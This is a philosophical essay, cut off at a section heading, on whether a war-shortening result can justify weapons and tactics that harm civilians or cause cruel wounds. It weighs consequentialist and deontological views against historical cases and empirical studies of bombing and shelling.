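# Can Ends Justify Cruel Means in War? Consequentialist and Rule-Based Objections to Weapons That Harm Civilians

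## Cruel weapons and the moral rules of war

The ethics of war asks when people may go to war and what they may do to one another once they are fighting. One of its central problems is a conflict between ends and means. Some weapons and tactics kill civilians, meaning people who neither belong to the fighting forces nor take a direct part in the fighting, and some injure soldiers in especially horrible ways. Philosophers disagree about whether a good result, such as an earlier surrender, can ever justify using them.

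Suppose a commander is besieging a city that an enemy garrison holds. The commander could end the siege within days by burning down one residential district. The garrison keeps no troops or stores there, but the soldiers' families live in it, and seeing it in flames should make the garrison surrender. About 2,000 residents would die. The alternative is to fight on for months with lawful weapons, aiming only at the garrison's positions. The commander's staff expect that to kill about 6,000 people: 3,000 soldiers from both sides combined, and 3,000 civilians who live too close to the fighting. These numbers are invented to favor burning the district, which would kill no soldiers and fewer civilians than the lawful siege.

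In *War and Massacre* (1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel described two kinds of moral thinking that conflict in such a choice. One puts first what will happen, and the other what one is doing. The commander is choosing between two death tolls and also between two acts, one of which is to burn families so that the soldiers who love them will give up. Nagel thought that few people are completely immune to either kind of reason. Someone who is sure that a measure's benefits outweigh its harms may still suspect that taking it would be wrong.

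### Two complaints against a weapon

Most people would call the fire cruel, and they could mean either of two things by it.

They could be objecting to the choice of victims. The residents of the district are not legitimate targets, and the objection would be just as strong if the commander's troops went from house to house and shot them cleanly. Or they could be objecting to the wounds. An enemy soldier in a trench is a legitimate target, yet many people who accept that the commander may shoot him would object to burning him alive. Nagel made the same distinction, dividing the absolute limits on warfare into limits on whom one may attack and limits on how one may attack even a legitimate target. He argued that flamethrowers and napalm violate the second kind of limit. Burns are so much more painful and disfiguring than other wounds, in his view, that using these weapons is an atrocity in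 any circumstances he could imagine, whoever the target is.

International law also treats the complaints separately. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law sets out two rules of customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than by treaty. Rule 70 bans means and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning injury to combatants beyond what the military purpose requires. Rule 71 bans indiscriminate weapons, which attackers cannot aim at a military target or whose effects they cannot confine to one.

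The complaint about victims extends beyond Rule 71, since a soldier can aim even an accurate rifle at a child. Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces Article 51 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, which forbids attackers to target civilians with any weapon. The article also forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among the civilian population, which comes close to describing the commander's fire.

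People can object to a weapon because of the wounds it causes or because of whom it harms, and answering one objection can leave the other unanswered. A flame weapon precise enough never to touch a civilian would still burn soldiers to death. A gas that painlessly killed a whole city in its sleep would raise no objection about wounds, but the objection to killing the residents would be overwhelming. Nagel believed that both objections rest on a single principle, that whatever one does to an enemy must respond to something about that person which makes the treatment appropriate. Someone who cares only about results doesn't need this principle and counts burnt soldiers and dead residents as harms in the same sum.

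### Five verdicts on the siege

Consequentialism is the view that only results make an act or rule right or wrong. Its best-known form is utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), utilitarians measure results by adding up everyone's well-being, and they count a harm to one person as much as the same harm to anyone else. An injury to a child in the enemy's city therefore counts as much as the same injury to the commander's own sergeant.

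Act-consequentialists hold that people should choose each act for its own expected results. They conclude that the commander should burn the district, because doing so raises the expected number of survivors by 4,000.

That verdict depends on the probability *p* that the fire brings the surrender. If the siege runs its full course when the fire fails, the expected toll of burning the district is 2,000 + (1 − *p*) × 6,000, which is below 6,000 only if *p* is greater than one third. Officers who overrate the effect of terror can easily get the answer wrong. They can also get it wrong by leaving out later consequences. Nagel, who was not a utilitarian, pointed out that an exceptional measure may look justified by its results in one conflict and yet set a precedent with disastrous effects in the long term.

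Few act-consequentialists would want commanders to make such calculations in the field. They almost always separate what makes an act wrong from how people should decide what to do. People often lack information, or could get it only with great effort. They make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and their biases distort their calculations. They will usually do more good by following simple rules, such as a rule against harming the innocent. So an act-consequentialist can consistently train every officer never to burn a district, and still believe that the officer who disobeyed on this occasion did the right thing.

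Rule-consequentialists cannot say that, because they hold that acts should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. In their view, an act that breaks such a rule is wrong even when breaking it would have saved lives. They conclude that the commander must fight on, provided that a general ban on burning inhabited districts saves more people over many wars than a permission would. That condition is a factual claim about how armies behave, and if that claim is false, their conclusion does not follow.

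Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they would produce better results. On this view, burning the district wrongs the people who live there, and the lower death toll does not by itself make it right.

This view differs from the belief that murder is an exceptionally bad result, since someone with that belief could still aim to minimise the number of murders. Rawling's *Deontology* distinguishes the consequentialist in this way, as someone who may have to kill an innocent person intentionally if nothing else will minimise such killings by others. If the enemy will burn three districts elsewhere unless the commander burns this one, someone trying to minimise burnings will burn it, while a stricter deontologist will refuse even though more districts will burn as a result.

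Deontologists disagree about how strict to be. Absolutists think the central prohibitions have no exceptions, so they conclude that the commander may not burn the district, whether the alternative is 6,000 deaths or 6 million. Absolutists of Nagel's type are not pacifists. They accept large-scale violence in a clearly just cause if it respects the prohibitions, and within those limits they try to bring about good results like everyone else.

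Threshold deontologists think that the prohibitions no longer hold once enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives an example in which torturing an innocent person is wrong if it saves two others but permissible if it saves a thousand. On this view, the commander must not burn the district unless 4,000 lives are enough to meet the threshold. Threshold deontologists then have the awkward task of explaining where the threshold lies and why.

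### From the war to the single attack

The argument so far does not depend on why the commander is fighting. Just war theory separates the question of why a war is fought from the question of how it is fought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* describes the theory as seeking a middle path between pacifism and the "realist" view that morality stops applying once war begins.

The justice of a war (in Latin, *jus ad bellum*) concerns the decision to fight and to keep fighting. *War and Moral Consistency*, a textbook chapter, lists the usual conditions: a just cause, proportionality, last resort, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, and a legitimate authority. The justice of its conduct (*jus in bello*) concerns particular acts within the war. An army can commit an atrocity while liberating a city from an invader, or obey every rule of conduct while invading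 a country in a war that should never have begun.

Proportionality and necessity appear in both halves of the theory, although necessity takes the form of last resort in the decision to go to war. The comparisons differ, because a government must compare the whole war with not fighting at all, while a commander does not have that option and decides only whether to make a particular attack. Soldiers' lives also count differently. Sparing the besiegers' lives is a reason to prefer one attack to another, but it cannot be a reason for starting the war, because without the war nobody would be shooting at them.

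An attack has to pass three tests of conduct: discrimination, proportionality and necessity. Before these tests apply, the weapons and tactics themselves must be lawful, a requirement that the International Committee of the Red Cross places ahead of the rules on who may be a target. States have tended to ban weapons of mass destruction one type at a time. In its 1996 opinion *Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice cited the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) as recent examples.

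Discrimination is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military targets. The commander breaks this rule by aiming the fire at people's homes.

The fire cannot be defended as proportionate, even though it kills 2,000 people where the siege would kill 6,000. Proportionality requires that unintended harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the good the attack achieves, so it applies only to deaths that the attackers foresee as a side effect of hitting a legitimate target. The burning district contains no such target. The commander intends the residents' suffering as a means of forcing the surrender, and the doctrine of double effect makes such harm harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen.

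Now suppose the garrison's main ammunition store stands in the district, and the commander plans to shell it at noon, expecting 30 people in the neighbouring houses to die. The attack passes the test of discrimination because the gunners are aiming at a military target with a weapon accurate enough to hit it. Burning the whole district to make sure of destroying the store would fail the test, because nobody can confine a fire like that to one building, and Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Once an attack passes, the commander must weigh the expected deaths against the military gain. If the store could keep the garrison's guns firing for another two months, many people would accept the 30 deaths. If it holds a few crates of old cartridges, the deaths are plainly excessive. Cases between those extremes are very hard to judge.

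Necessity is the rule that attackers may not inflict a harm if they could reach the same goal with less harm and without undue burden. Suppose the noon attack is proportionate, and the commander then learns that the residents spend every night in shelters across the river. Shelling the store at midnight would also destroy it and would kill perhaps two people. The noon attack is now wrong, though it is as proportionate as before. The encyclopedia's entry on war makes the same point about self-defense. Killing someone who threatens my life may be proportionate, but it is unnecessary if I could stop her by knocking her out. Proportionality compares an attack with letting the threat continue, while necessity compares it with the other ways of dealing with the threat. The law has a version of the necessity test, the duty to take "all feasible precautions" when choosing weapons and methods, which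 the entry describes as largely ignored.

The underlying morality may be less clear-cut than the sequence suggests. The same entry accepts that intended killings are worse than unintended ones, other things equal, but doubts that the difference is large enough to justify a near-absolute ban on the first and broad permission for the second. It defends the sharp line partly on practical grounds, since soldiers need a principle they can apply and have far less information than they would need to weigh lives in war.

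The two main schools of contemporary just war theory disagree about whether the commander's cause should affect any of these tests. Traditionalists, whose central text is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), defend the principles behind the present law, which are that nobody may target civilians and that soldiers may target one another whatever they are fighting for. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) describes revisionists as a school led by Jeff McMahan. They start from the idea of liability, that people can lose, through their own conduct, the right not to suffer a given harm. They argue that soldiers who resist an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose that right, so if the commander is the invader, even the careful midnight shelling is wrong. Some also question whether every civilian on the unjust side keeps full protection. Most revisionists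 would still leave the law much as it is. According to *Just War Theory*, they believe that stricter rules could not win wide agreement and that trying to impose them would undermine the authority of the existing rules.

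## The argument that cruelty saves lives by shortening wars

The commander who burns the residential district relies on an old idea, that a harsh act which ends a war early is kinder than a restrained war that drags on. An act-consequentialist who counted only deaths could put the argument like this:

1. Using this cruel method now would lead to fewer deaths in total than any other course, because it would end the war sooner.
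2. If one course can be expected to lead to fewer deaths than any other, it is right to take it.
3. Therefore it is right to use this cruel method now.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is a causal claim about how enemies react to suffering, which historians and political scientists can test. Premise 2 is a moral claim, which casualty figures cannot prove or disprove. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe condemned the atomic bombing of Japan without disputing that it had probably saved a great many lives. Equally, showing that terror seldom works does not show that it would be wrong if it did.

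A single long and brutal war refutes the claim that harsh wars are always short. Harshness has almost certainly shortened some wars, but knowing this gives a commander very little help, because the commander needs to estimate how likely a particular act is to end the current war.

### Lieber, Moltke and Truman

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Francis Lieber, a German-born jurist who drafted the rules of conduct that the Union army issued in 1863, during the American Civil War. Article 29 of the Lieber Code says that vigorous wars are better for humanity and that "sharp wars are brief." In *What is a Just War?* (2016), the historian D. H. Dilbeck writes that this was perhaps Lieber's core assumption about just warfare. Lieber thought that the goal of war was a return to peace. According to *Sharp Wars are Brief*, a paper on the ethics behind the code, he feared that too much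 regulation would delay that return.

Lieber defended vigorous war against every part of the enemy's structure, but, as HistoryNet notes, only within the recognised limits of lawful warfare. Article 16 of the code, which Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026) reproduces, states that military necessity does not admit of cruelty, and it forbids torture outright. However, it defines cruelty as inflicting suffering for its own sake or for revenge, and the commander at the siege wants neither. Someone who burns families to end a war sooner is not cruel in Lieber's sense, so other rules are needed to forbid it.

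The maxim puts those other rules at risk. *Sharp Wars are Brief* calls it "a horrible argument" because people can use it against almost any regulation of war, sensible or not. Shooting prisoners would free their guards for the front, and leaving the enemy's wounded to die would save doctors' time. If speed is what makes war humane, it is hard to see why an army should spare the prisoners or treat the wounded.

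Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870–71, was more willing to draw such conclusions. In an 1880 letter to the jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli, he wrote that the greatest kindness in war is to end it quickly. He would therefore have allowed every method except the "absolutely objectionable" ones, but he did not say which those were. He rejected the principle that armies may only try to weaken the enemy's military forces, and wanted to attack the enemy's finances, railways, stores and even prestige. In 1902 the German General Staff taught its officers that applying severe measures ruthlessly is often the only true humanity.

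President Harry Truman used similar reasoning on 9 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Nagasaki. In *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference*, Truman (1945) said that his government had used the atomic bomb "to shorten the agony of war" and to save the lives of thousands of young Americans. This is not a full act-consequentialist defence, because it mentions only American lives. He also said that the bomb had been used against those who attacked Pearl Harbor and who starved and executed prisoners, which sounds like retribution, though most of the people it killed had done none of these things. Finally, he described Hiroshima as a military base, chosen to avoid killing civilians as far as possible, which he would not have needed to say if a lower death toll were justification enough.

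A better version of Truman's argument also counts Japanese lives. It holds that months of blockade and conventional bombing followed by an invasion would have killed more people, of all nationalities, than the two bombs did. Gabriella Blum, a law professor, has proposed a legal defence of "humanitarian necessity" that goes further and doesn't count lives saved among the attacker's compatriots. It would cover someone who breaks the laws of war to reduce harm to other people, provided that the reduction is significant, the act can reasonably be expected to bring it about directly, and no less harmful way exists. Blum points out that we can see and count the people a bomb kills, while the people who would have died in the invasion it prevented remain imaginary to us, though they would have been just as real. I think this is the strongest point in the argument's favour, and it holds even if Truman's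 motives were mixed.

### How likely a surrender must be

Suppose a war will kill another 100,000 people if it runs its course. One side has a weapon that would kill 20,000 people and has probability *p* of ending the war at once. If the weapon fails, the war continues as before. Calculated as for the siege, the expected death toll of using it is 20,000 + (1 − *p*) × 100,000. This is below 100,000 only if *p* is greater than 20%, so even a weapon that failed three times out of four would save lives on average.

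The required probability of success is higher if failure makes the enemy fight harder. If a failed attack adds 10,000 deaths to the rest of the war, the expected toll becomes 20,000 + (1 − *p*) × 110,000, and *p* must now exceed about 27%.

Both calculations assume that the war would certainly continue without the weapon, but often it might not. If there is a probability *q* that the enemy is about to surrender anyway, the expected toll of holding back is (1 − *q*) × 100,000. Ignoring the hardening effect, the weapon then saves lives only if *p* − *q* is greater than 20 percentage points. If the odds of an immediate surrender are already even, *p* has to exceed 70%. The bombing must therefore make surrender a good deal more likely than it already was, and the fact that an enemy gave up afterward isn't enough to show that it did.

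The weapon must also have a lower expected toll than the alternatives. If better peace terms would reduce the expected toll to 60,000, the weapon does better only if *p* exceeds 60%. Defenders of harsh methods usually compare them with fighting the war to its end, the alternative that makes those methods look best.

### Gas as a humane weapon

Some people have similarly defended poison gas as humane because it disables more soldiers than it kills. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, most delegations supported a ban on shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer and historian, opposed it. He observed that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and now used both without scruple. He also thought it illogical to worry about choking men with gas when everyone accepted that a navy could sink an ironclad at midnight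 and leave hundreds of sailors to drown.

Unlike Mahan, who argued about gas before armies had used it, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane defended chemical warfare in *Callinicus* (1925), after more than three years of its use in the First World War. Haldane put the death rate from mustard gas at about one casualty in forty. He had nearly suffocated more than once and had been wounded by shells, and he considered a septic shell wound far worse than suffocation.

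American figures for the First World War support the same conclusion. About 2% of gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter of soldiers hit by other weapons. Part of that gap arises because the second figure includes men killed outright by shells and bullets. Among soldiers who lived long enough to receive medical care, about 8% of those with other battle wounds died, still roughly four times the rate for gas.

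Death rates don't measure survivors' lung and eye damage, or the fear of soldiers who fought for weeks under threat of gas. They also vary with equipment, since soldiers without good masks died much more often. The larger problem is that a death rate per casualty doesn't measure total deaths. Gas would have saved lives if armies had fired it instead of high explosive, but they fired both, often using gas to force men out of shelter or into masks so that other weapons could kill them more easily. Gas did not end the war quickly either. Germany launched its first large gas attack on the Western Front in April 1915, the Allies replied in kind within months, and the fighting went on until November 1918.

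### Moltke's own war

The Franco-Prussian War is poor evidence for Moltke's maxim. It began in July 1870, and by early September the Prussians and their allies had captured Napoleon III and his army at Sedan. The French then formed a Government of National Defence and kept fighting, while irregulars known as *francs-tireurs* ambushed German troops. In reprisal, the Germans burned houses and villages and killed male residents. They also put prominent locals on trains to deter attacks. These measures embittered the population, and the fighting became more savage.

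While Paris held out under siege, Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister president, wanted to bombard the city because he feared that other powers would intervene if the war went on. The guns opened fire in January 1871, but Paris surrendered because a breakout and an uprising had failed and food was about to run out, not because of the bombardment. Moltke admitted in his letter that the war had lasted four months after its outcome was settled, though he blamed the French government.

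A defender of Moltke could answer that the French might have resisted even longer against a gentler enemy, and there is no way to test this. The siege of Paris also complicates the story, because starving a city is harsh on civilians too, and hunger seems to have forced the surrender after shelling had failed to.

Azerbaijan won its 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days and took the rest of the territory in a single day of heavy fighting in September 2023. These fast victories support Lieber's preference for vigour, but they do little to support the case for terrorising civilians. An army that destroys its opponent's ability to fight does not have to guess how frightened families will react. Attacking civilians relies on that guess, because the army controls how much violence it inflicts but not whether the enemy gives in.

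### What made Japan surrender?

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days later and invaded Manchuria on 9 August, hours before the second bomb fell on Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The two bombings and the Soviet entry into the war came within four days, so historians have found it very hard to separate their effects.

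The case for the atomic bombs rests partly on American government surveys from 1946, which described how the bombing of Hiroshima helped break a deadlock in Tokyo between leaders who would accept the Allied terms and leaders who wanted to fight on. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, wrote in 1947 that the destruction of the two cities had ended the war. The historian Ernest May argued in 1955 that the Soviet declaration of war forced Japan's rulers to accept the terms. Others have since maintained that the Soviet invasion was decisive and that the bombs alone would not have been. Many historians now believe that the bombs and the invasion together caused the surrender.

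The bombs could have shortened the war even if they were only one of the causes of Japan's surrender. If Japan would have fought on after either the bombs or the Soviet attack alone, and gave in only because it suffered both, then the war would have lasted longer without the bombs, and Truman's causal claim would be correct. The claim fails if the Soviet attack alone would have produced a surrender at nearly the same time. In the terms of the invented war, this depends on how large *q* was. A historian can give the bombs an important role in the actual decision and still believe that *q* was high.

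Act-consequentialists judge an act by its expected results, so hindsight does not settle whether the atomic bombings were justified. American leaders did know at the time that the Soviet Union had promised to enter the war. Even if the bombing of Hiroshima passes the test, the bombing of Nagasaki needs its own estimate of how much destroying a second city three days later added to the chance of surrender.

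### Bombing to coerce governments

Evidence from any single war is open to dispute, so political scientists have compared many wars. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) analysed more than thirty air campaigns, including those against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He concluded that air power can coerce a government when it attacks the enemy's military strategy, and that success did not depend on attacking the economy, the population or the leaders.

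In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Horowitz and Reiter tested a similar hypothesis statistically on every attempt at coercion through air power between 1917 and 1999. They counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36%) succeeded, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

The 36% is higher than both the 20% and the 27% in the invented war, but it is misleading to treat this as support for the argument. A success in this count means that the target gave in to a demand, which need not have ended a war. The figure also covers threats against all kinds of targets. Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable, while greater civilian vulnerability had no effect on success. If they are right, the 36% gives no reason to think that hurting civilians produced the successes.

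Scholars still dispute the record. An essay in War on the Rocks, written 25 years after Pape's book, criticises his account of strategic attack, citing newer interpretations of his cases and later evidence of what air power can do. These arguments could restore some confidence in bombing factories or command centres without supporting the bombing of homes.

Simple comparisons between states may also make cruelty look less effective than it is. Governments often attack civilians when a war is going badly, so states that do this would tend to lose even if the attacks helped them. Researchers have tried to avoid this bias by comparing villages within a single war, where attacks fell almost at random.

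### Shelled villages in Chechnya

The most striking result in favour of harshness comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base whose doctrine was to fire at random intervals to make movement dangerous for insurgents. Much of the rest came from a base where soldiers were often drunk or fired by accident. Because the choice of villages shelled had little to do with their characteristics, Lyall could compare shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled.

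Lyall paired each shelled village with an unshelled one, matching them on population, poverty, terrain, the presence of Russian troops and recent fighting, among other things. Then he counted insurgent attacks in the ninety days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The drop in the shelled villages was larger by about half an attack per strike, a reduction of 24%. He found no sign that the insurgents had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages.

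He argues that shelling showed villagers that the insurgents could not protect them and that having insurgents nearby was dangerous. This gave villagers reason to press the fighters to stop, and fighters who depended on them had to take that pressure seriously.

So indiscriminate violence can suppress attacks. Lyall's numbers also allow a rough estimate of whether it saved lives. He estimated that the strikes prevented about 81 attacks and so spared about 71 soldiers on the Russian side, but they killed at least 265 people. Even if the shelling spared 120 soldiers, the top of his range, it killed more than twice as many people as it spared. An act-consequentialist should therefore condemn it, unless it had large later benefits. Lyall warned against drawing conclusions about the war's outcome from ninety-day windows. He also called such attacks morally abhorrent and a war crime, and noted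 that he could not compare them with an attempt to win the villagers over.

### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found that heavier bombing of hamlets in South Vietnam increased, rather than reduced, control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, over the following months. They used records on more than 10,000 hamlets, and the result held up under several statistical methods.

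If a government punishes only people who help the rebels, staying out of the rebellion is the safe choice. But bombing a hamlet kills helpers and bystanders alike, so staying neutral no longer protects anyone, while joining the rebels may at least bring some protection.

Kocher and his co-authors suggested two reasons why their result differs from Lyall's. Chechen insurgents were organised village by village, so their neighbours could put pressure on them, whereas the Viet Cong had a strict hierarchy and outside support. The studies also measured different things. If a village has few attacks, the government may control it, or the rebels may control it so completely that they have no reason to attack.

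In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) criticised the method of the earlier Vietnam study, which used insurgent strength in July and August 1969 to isolate the effect of bombing in September. This method works only if earlier insurgent strength affects later strength through bombing alone, which is unlikely.

Their own design relies on how the American military rounded its security scores. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 to 5 for each hamlet, then rounded it to the nearest whole number. Planners who used the ratings to choose targets saw only the rounded score. A hamlet at 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one at 2.51 as a 3, although they were practically the same, and the hamlet just below the rounding threshold was more likely to be bombed. Comparing hamlets just above and below these thresholds is therefore close to a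 randomized experiment.

Bombing again backfired. Going from no air strikes to the average level raised the probability of a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, in a sample where 38% of observations had one. It also raised the probability of Viet Cong political activity by 25 points and of an attack by 9 points. Bombing made the local government less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary schools. Dell and Querubin found little evidence that bombing one village improved security in others nearby.

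A believer in sharp wars may say that the Americans were not harsh enough. They already dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam, but Dell and Querubin accept that their findings cannot show what far greater force, such as nuclear weapons, would have done. Harsher methods have defeated insurgents elsewhere. In Kenya in the 1950s, the British forced more than a million Kikuyu into guarded villages, where guards starved, beat and killed many of them. The policy helped defeat the Mau Mau uprising by 1956.

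None of these studies measures whether the cruel method reduces the number of people who die in a whole war. They count attacks, territory or concessions. Still, they make it hard to assume that frightened people will give in. In Vietnam, where the evidence is strongest, bombing populated areas strengthened the enemy. Shelling in Chechnya weakened the enemy but appears to have killed more people than it saved. A commander who wants to claim a 27% chance of success needs specific evidence about the enemy he faces, which the general record does not provide.

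### Must the victims give in?

Suppose that in some war a cruel weapon would save lives by bringing an early surrender. The enemy could save even more lives by surrendering before anyone used it. Act-consequentialism applies to both sides, so it seems to imply that the victims act wrongly if they keep resisting, and that the more terrible the threat, the stronger their duty to surrender.

People who defend harsh methods tend to blame the other side for not surrendering sooner. Moltke blamed the French for prolonging a lost war, and some historians have blamed Japan's leaders for the deaths of the summer of 1945. Critics object that this holds the victims responsible for cruelty that the attacker chose, and that the attacker has no authority to give them a role in its plan. Parents can divide up the work of raising a child and hold each other responsible for their shares. Two states at war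 have not agreed that one will strike hard and the other will give up, and no higher authority has assigned them those roles.

The best reply is that act-consequentialism has no general rule in favour of surrender. A surrender may save lives this month and still have worse results overall. The defenders have to consider how the conqueror would treat them and whether help might arrive. France sent Adolphe Thiers around Europe in 1870 to look for support, and the Prussian crown prince worried that December that delay was helping the French. John Stuart Mill argued that resistance can be worthwhile even when it fails, because conquerors will think twice about attacking a nation known to fight to the last, just as a big boy will think twice about bullying a little one with that reputation. Two act-consequentialists on opposite sides, with different information, may each be right to keep fighting.

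Critics can also reply that the attacker could shorten the war by demanding less. After Sedan, Prussia could have offered peace without insisting on Alsace and part of Lorraine, and an honest calculation would have included that option. Moltke treated his own side's war aims as fixed and the French will to resist as the thing that had to change, which act-consequentialism does not permit.

In some cases an act-consequentialist will accept the conclusion. Leaders act wrongly when they send thousands of people to die in a war they have already lost and could end on tolerable terms. Many opponents of consequentialism would agree, since just war theory requires a reasonable prospect of success. An act-consequentialist can also think that people were wrong to fight on without blaming them, because blame is a further act with its own results, and condemning people for defending their homes might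 encourage the next invader.

This reply is a good answer to the charge that victims must always submit, but it makes the original argument harder to defend. If Mill is right that later aggressors learn from how victims behave, later armies will also learn from cruelty that succeeds, so Nagel's worry about precedent applies too. Suppose that using the weapon in the invented war would encourage others to copy it, causing an expected 30,000 additional deaths. The probability of surrender would then have to exceed 50% rather than 20%.

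## Rules of war justified by their results

Many consequentialists distrust the estimates commanders make in the field and support a firm ban on attacking civilians because of its results. They compare policies rather than single acts. An army can let its commanders decide case by case, or it can forbid such attacks and accept that people will sometimes die because of the ban.

### When a ban does better than judgement

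Imagine an army that lets its commanders commit an atrocity whenever they judge that it will save lives overall. Each correct judgement saves 10,000 lives, and each mistaken one costs 20,000. A ban that everyone obeyed would bring neither the gain nor the loss. If *a* is the share of these judgements that are correct, the average gain per atrocity is

10,000*a* − 20,000(1 − *a*) = 30,000*a* − 20,000 lives.

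This is positive only if *a* exceeds two thirds. Commanders who are right 60% of the time do better than chance, but they still lose an average of 2,000 lives per atrocity.

The two-in-three standard is hard to meet, even for experienced officers, if useful atrocities are rare. Suppose that 100 commanders each consider one atrocity, that it would help in only ten of the cases, and that each commander has a 90% chance of judging the case correctly. On average, nine of the ten useful atrocities and nine of the ninety useless ones go ahead. Half of the atrocities committed are therefore mistakes, and the result is a net loss of 90,000 lives, even though the commanders are very good judges.

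Even a correct judgement can have bad effects later, because enemies retaliate, as the Allies did with gas, and other armies copy what worked. If each atrocity leads to another 4,000 deaths in this way, commanders have to be right more than 80% of the time to do better than the ban. If it leads to another 10,000, even commanders who are always right would do no better than the ban.

A precedent does most damage when it breaks a rule that many others depend on. After the Second World War, the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wrote that the ban on deliberately terrorising civilians was the "last vestige" of the claim that law can regulate war at all (quoted in Fenrick 1997, *Attacking the Enemy Civilian as a Punishable Offense*).

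The argument fails with other numbers. If a mistake led to only 2,000 deaths and nobody retaliated or did the same, commanders would need to be right just one time in six, and the ban would do more harm than good. So the case for the ban depends on how well officers judge and how other armies respond. The bombing of hamlets in Vietnam backfired, which suggests that real planners can often be wrong.

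### Brandt's rules for nations that do not know their strength

The American philosopher Richard Brandt worked out the best-known version of this view. In *Utilitarianism and the rules of war*, Brandt (1972) asked which rules rational and impartial people would choose for all wars. He returned to the question in a talk at West Point, printed in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee, 1980), where he imagined nations meeting to agree on the laws of war. Each expects to fight someday, but none knows whether it will be stronger or better equipped than its enemy. A nation that knew it would have the larger bomber fleet would want lax rules on bombing, but one that might equally well be bombed has to consider both positions. Brandt believed that such nations would choose the rules with the greatest expected benefit for everyone, and that these rules then bind absolutely.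 He agreed with Nagel that some acts are out of bounds in war, but disagreed about why.

Brandt added that acceptable rules must allow a nation the force it needs to defeat its enemy in a serious war, because no nation will hold that force back. He therefore treated rules that put an army at no disadvantage separately from rules that might make it lose the war.

The first group is easy to defend. Killing prisoners or abusing the people of an occupied town causes great suffering and contributes little or nothing to victory, so impartial nations would ban it outright. *Military necessity* (Hayashi, 2017), a study of the law, finds that states do typically impose unqualified bans on conduct that is both inhumane and useless. Hayashi thinks it is an exaggeration to say that armies give up only what they don't want. The 1899 Hague conference banned three weapons that historians have called militarily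 dubious (asphyxiating gas, expanding "dum-dum" bullets and munitions dropped from balloons). But gas can be effective against the right target, at the right moment and in the right dose, and the law came to ban it completely. A ban can also last longer than the self-interest behind it. Medieval captors spared prisoners largely for ransom, but modern armies must spare them without payment.

For the second, harder group, Brandt proposed that an army may destroy the lives and property of enemy civilians on a large scale only if it has good evidence that doing so will significantly improve its chance of victory. The value of victory to everyone concerned, multiplied by the increase in its probability, has to exceed the harm to both sides, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

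If victory in a war is worth as much as saving 500,000 lives, a raid that is certain to kill 20,000 people must raise the probability of victory by more than 4 percentage points to be justified by its results. If the government values victory at 5 million lives instead, an increase of just over 0.4 points is enough.

This rule does not forbid attacks on civilians as such, and it brings back the kind of calculation that a ban was supposed to remove. At West Point, Brandt wanted something simpler for use in battle. He said an officer "must go by a book", since judicious weighing is unlikely in the heat of combat. His example was a US Army manual for field commanders that ruled out atomic weapons that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He liked the form of this rule because an officer could apply it with the army's casualty tables and a population map,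 though he did not claim that 5% was the right figure.

He also insisted that enemy lives count in full, including those of soldiers, who usually had no part in the decision to go to war. On that basis he criticised the United States for dropping a second atomic bomb on Japan without first negotiating patiently.

A blog post, *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008), objects that impartial people need not choose Brandt's rules. John Rawls, who made this kind of thought experiment famous, concluded that the choosers would protect whoever ends up worst off rather than maximise the total benefit. Others might refuse on principle to treat a few people badly for the sake of the rest, or might see no reason to show an aggressor mercy at its victims' expense. This is a fair criticism of the method, since impartiality excludes rules that favour one's own side but allows many others.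 It does less to weaken the case for banning attacks on civilians, because Rawls's choosers, who fear ending up in the burning district, would probably want that ban at least as much as Brandt's would.

Nagel found a more serious problem in his reply to Brandt, in the same volume by Rains and McRee. Brandt had argued that NATO could use tactical nuclear weapons if the values at stake justified fighting with every legal weapon and no other defence could succeed. Nagel pointed out that this is advice only for the side that is in the right. The matching advice for the other side is "If you're in the wrong, surrender", and no government at war will think that applies to it. Each side can set the value of its victory as high as it likes, whether it is fighting for liberty or for socialism. In the example of the raid, raising the figure from 500,000 lives to 5 million made a tiny military advantage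 outweigh 20,000 deaths. Nagel concluded that the rules of war must be ones that mortal enemies could both recognise.

### Rules that ignore who is in the right

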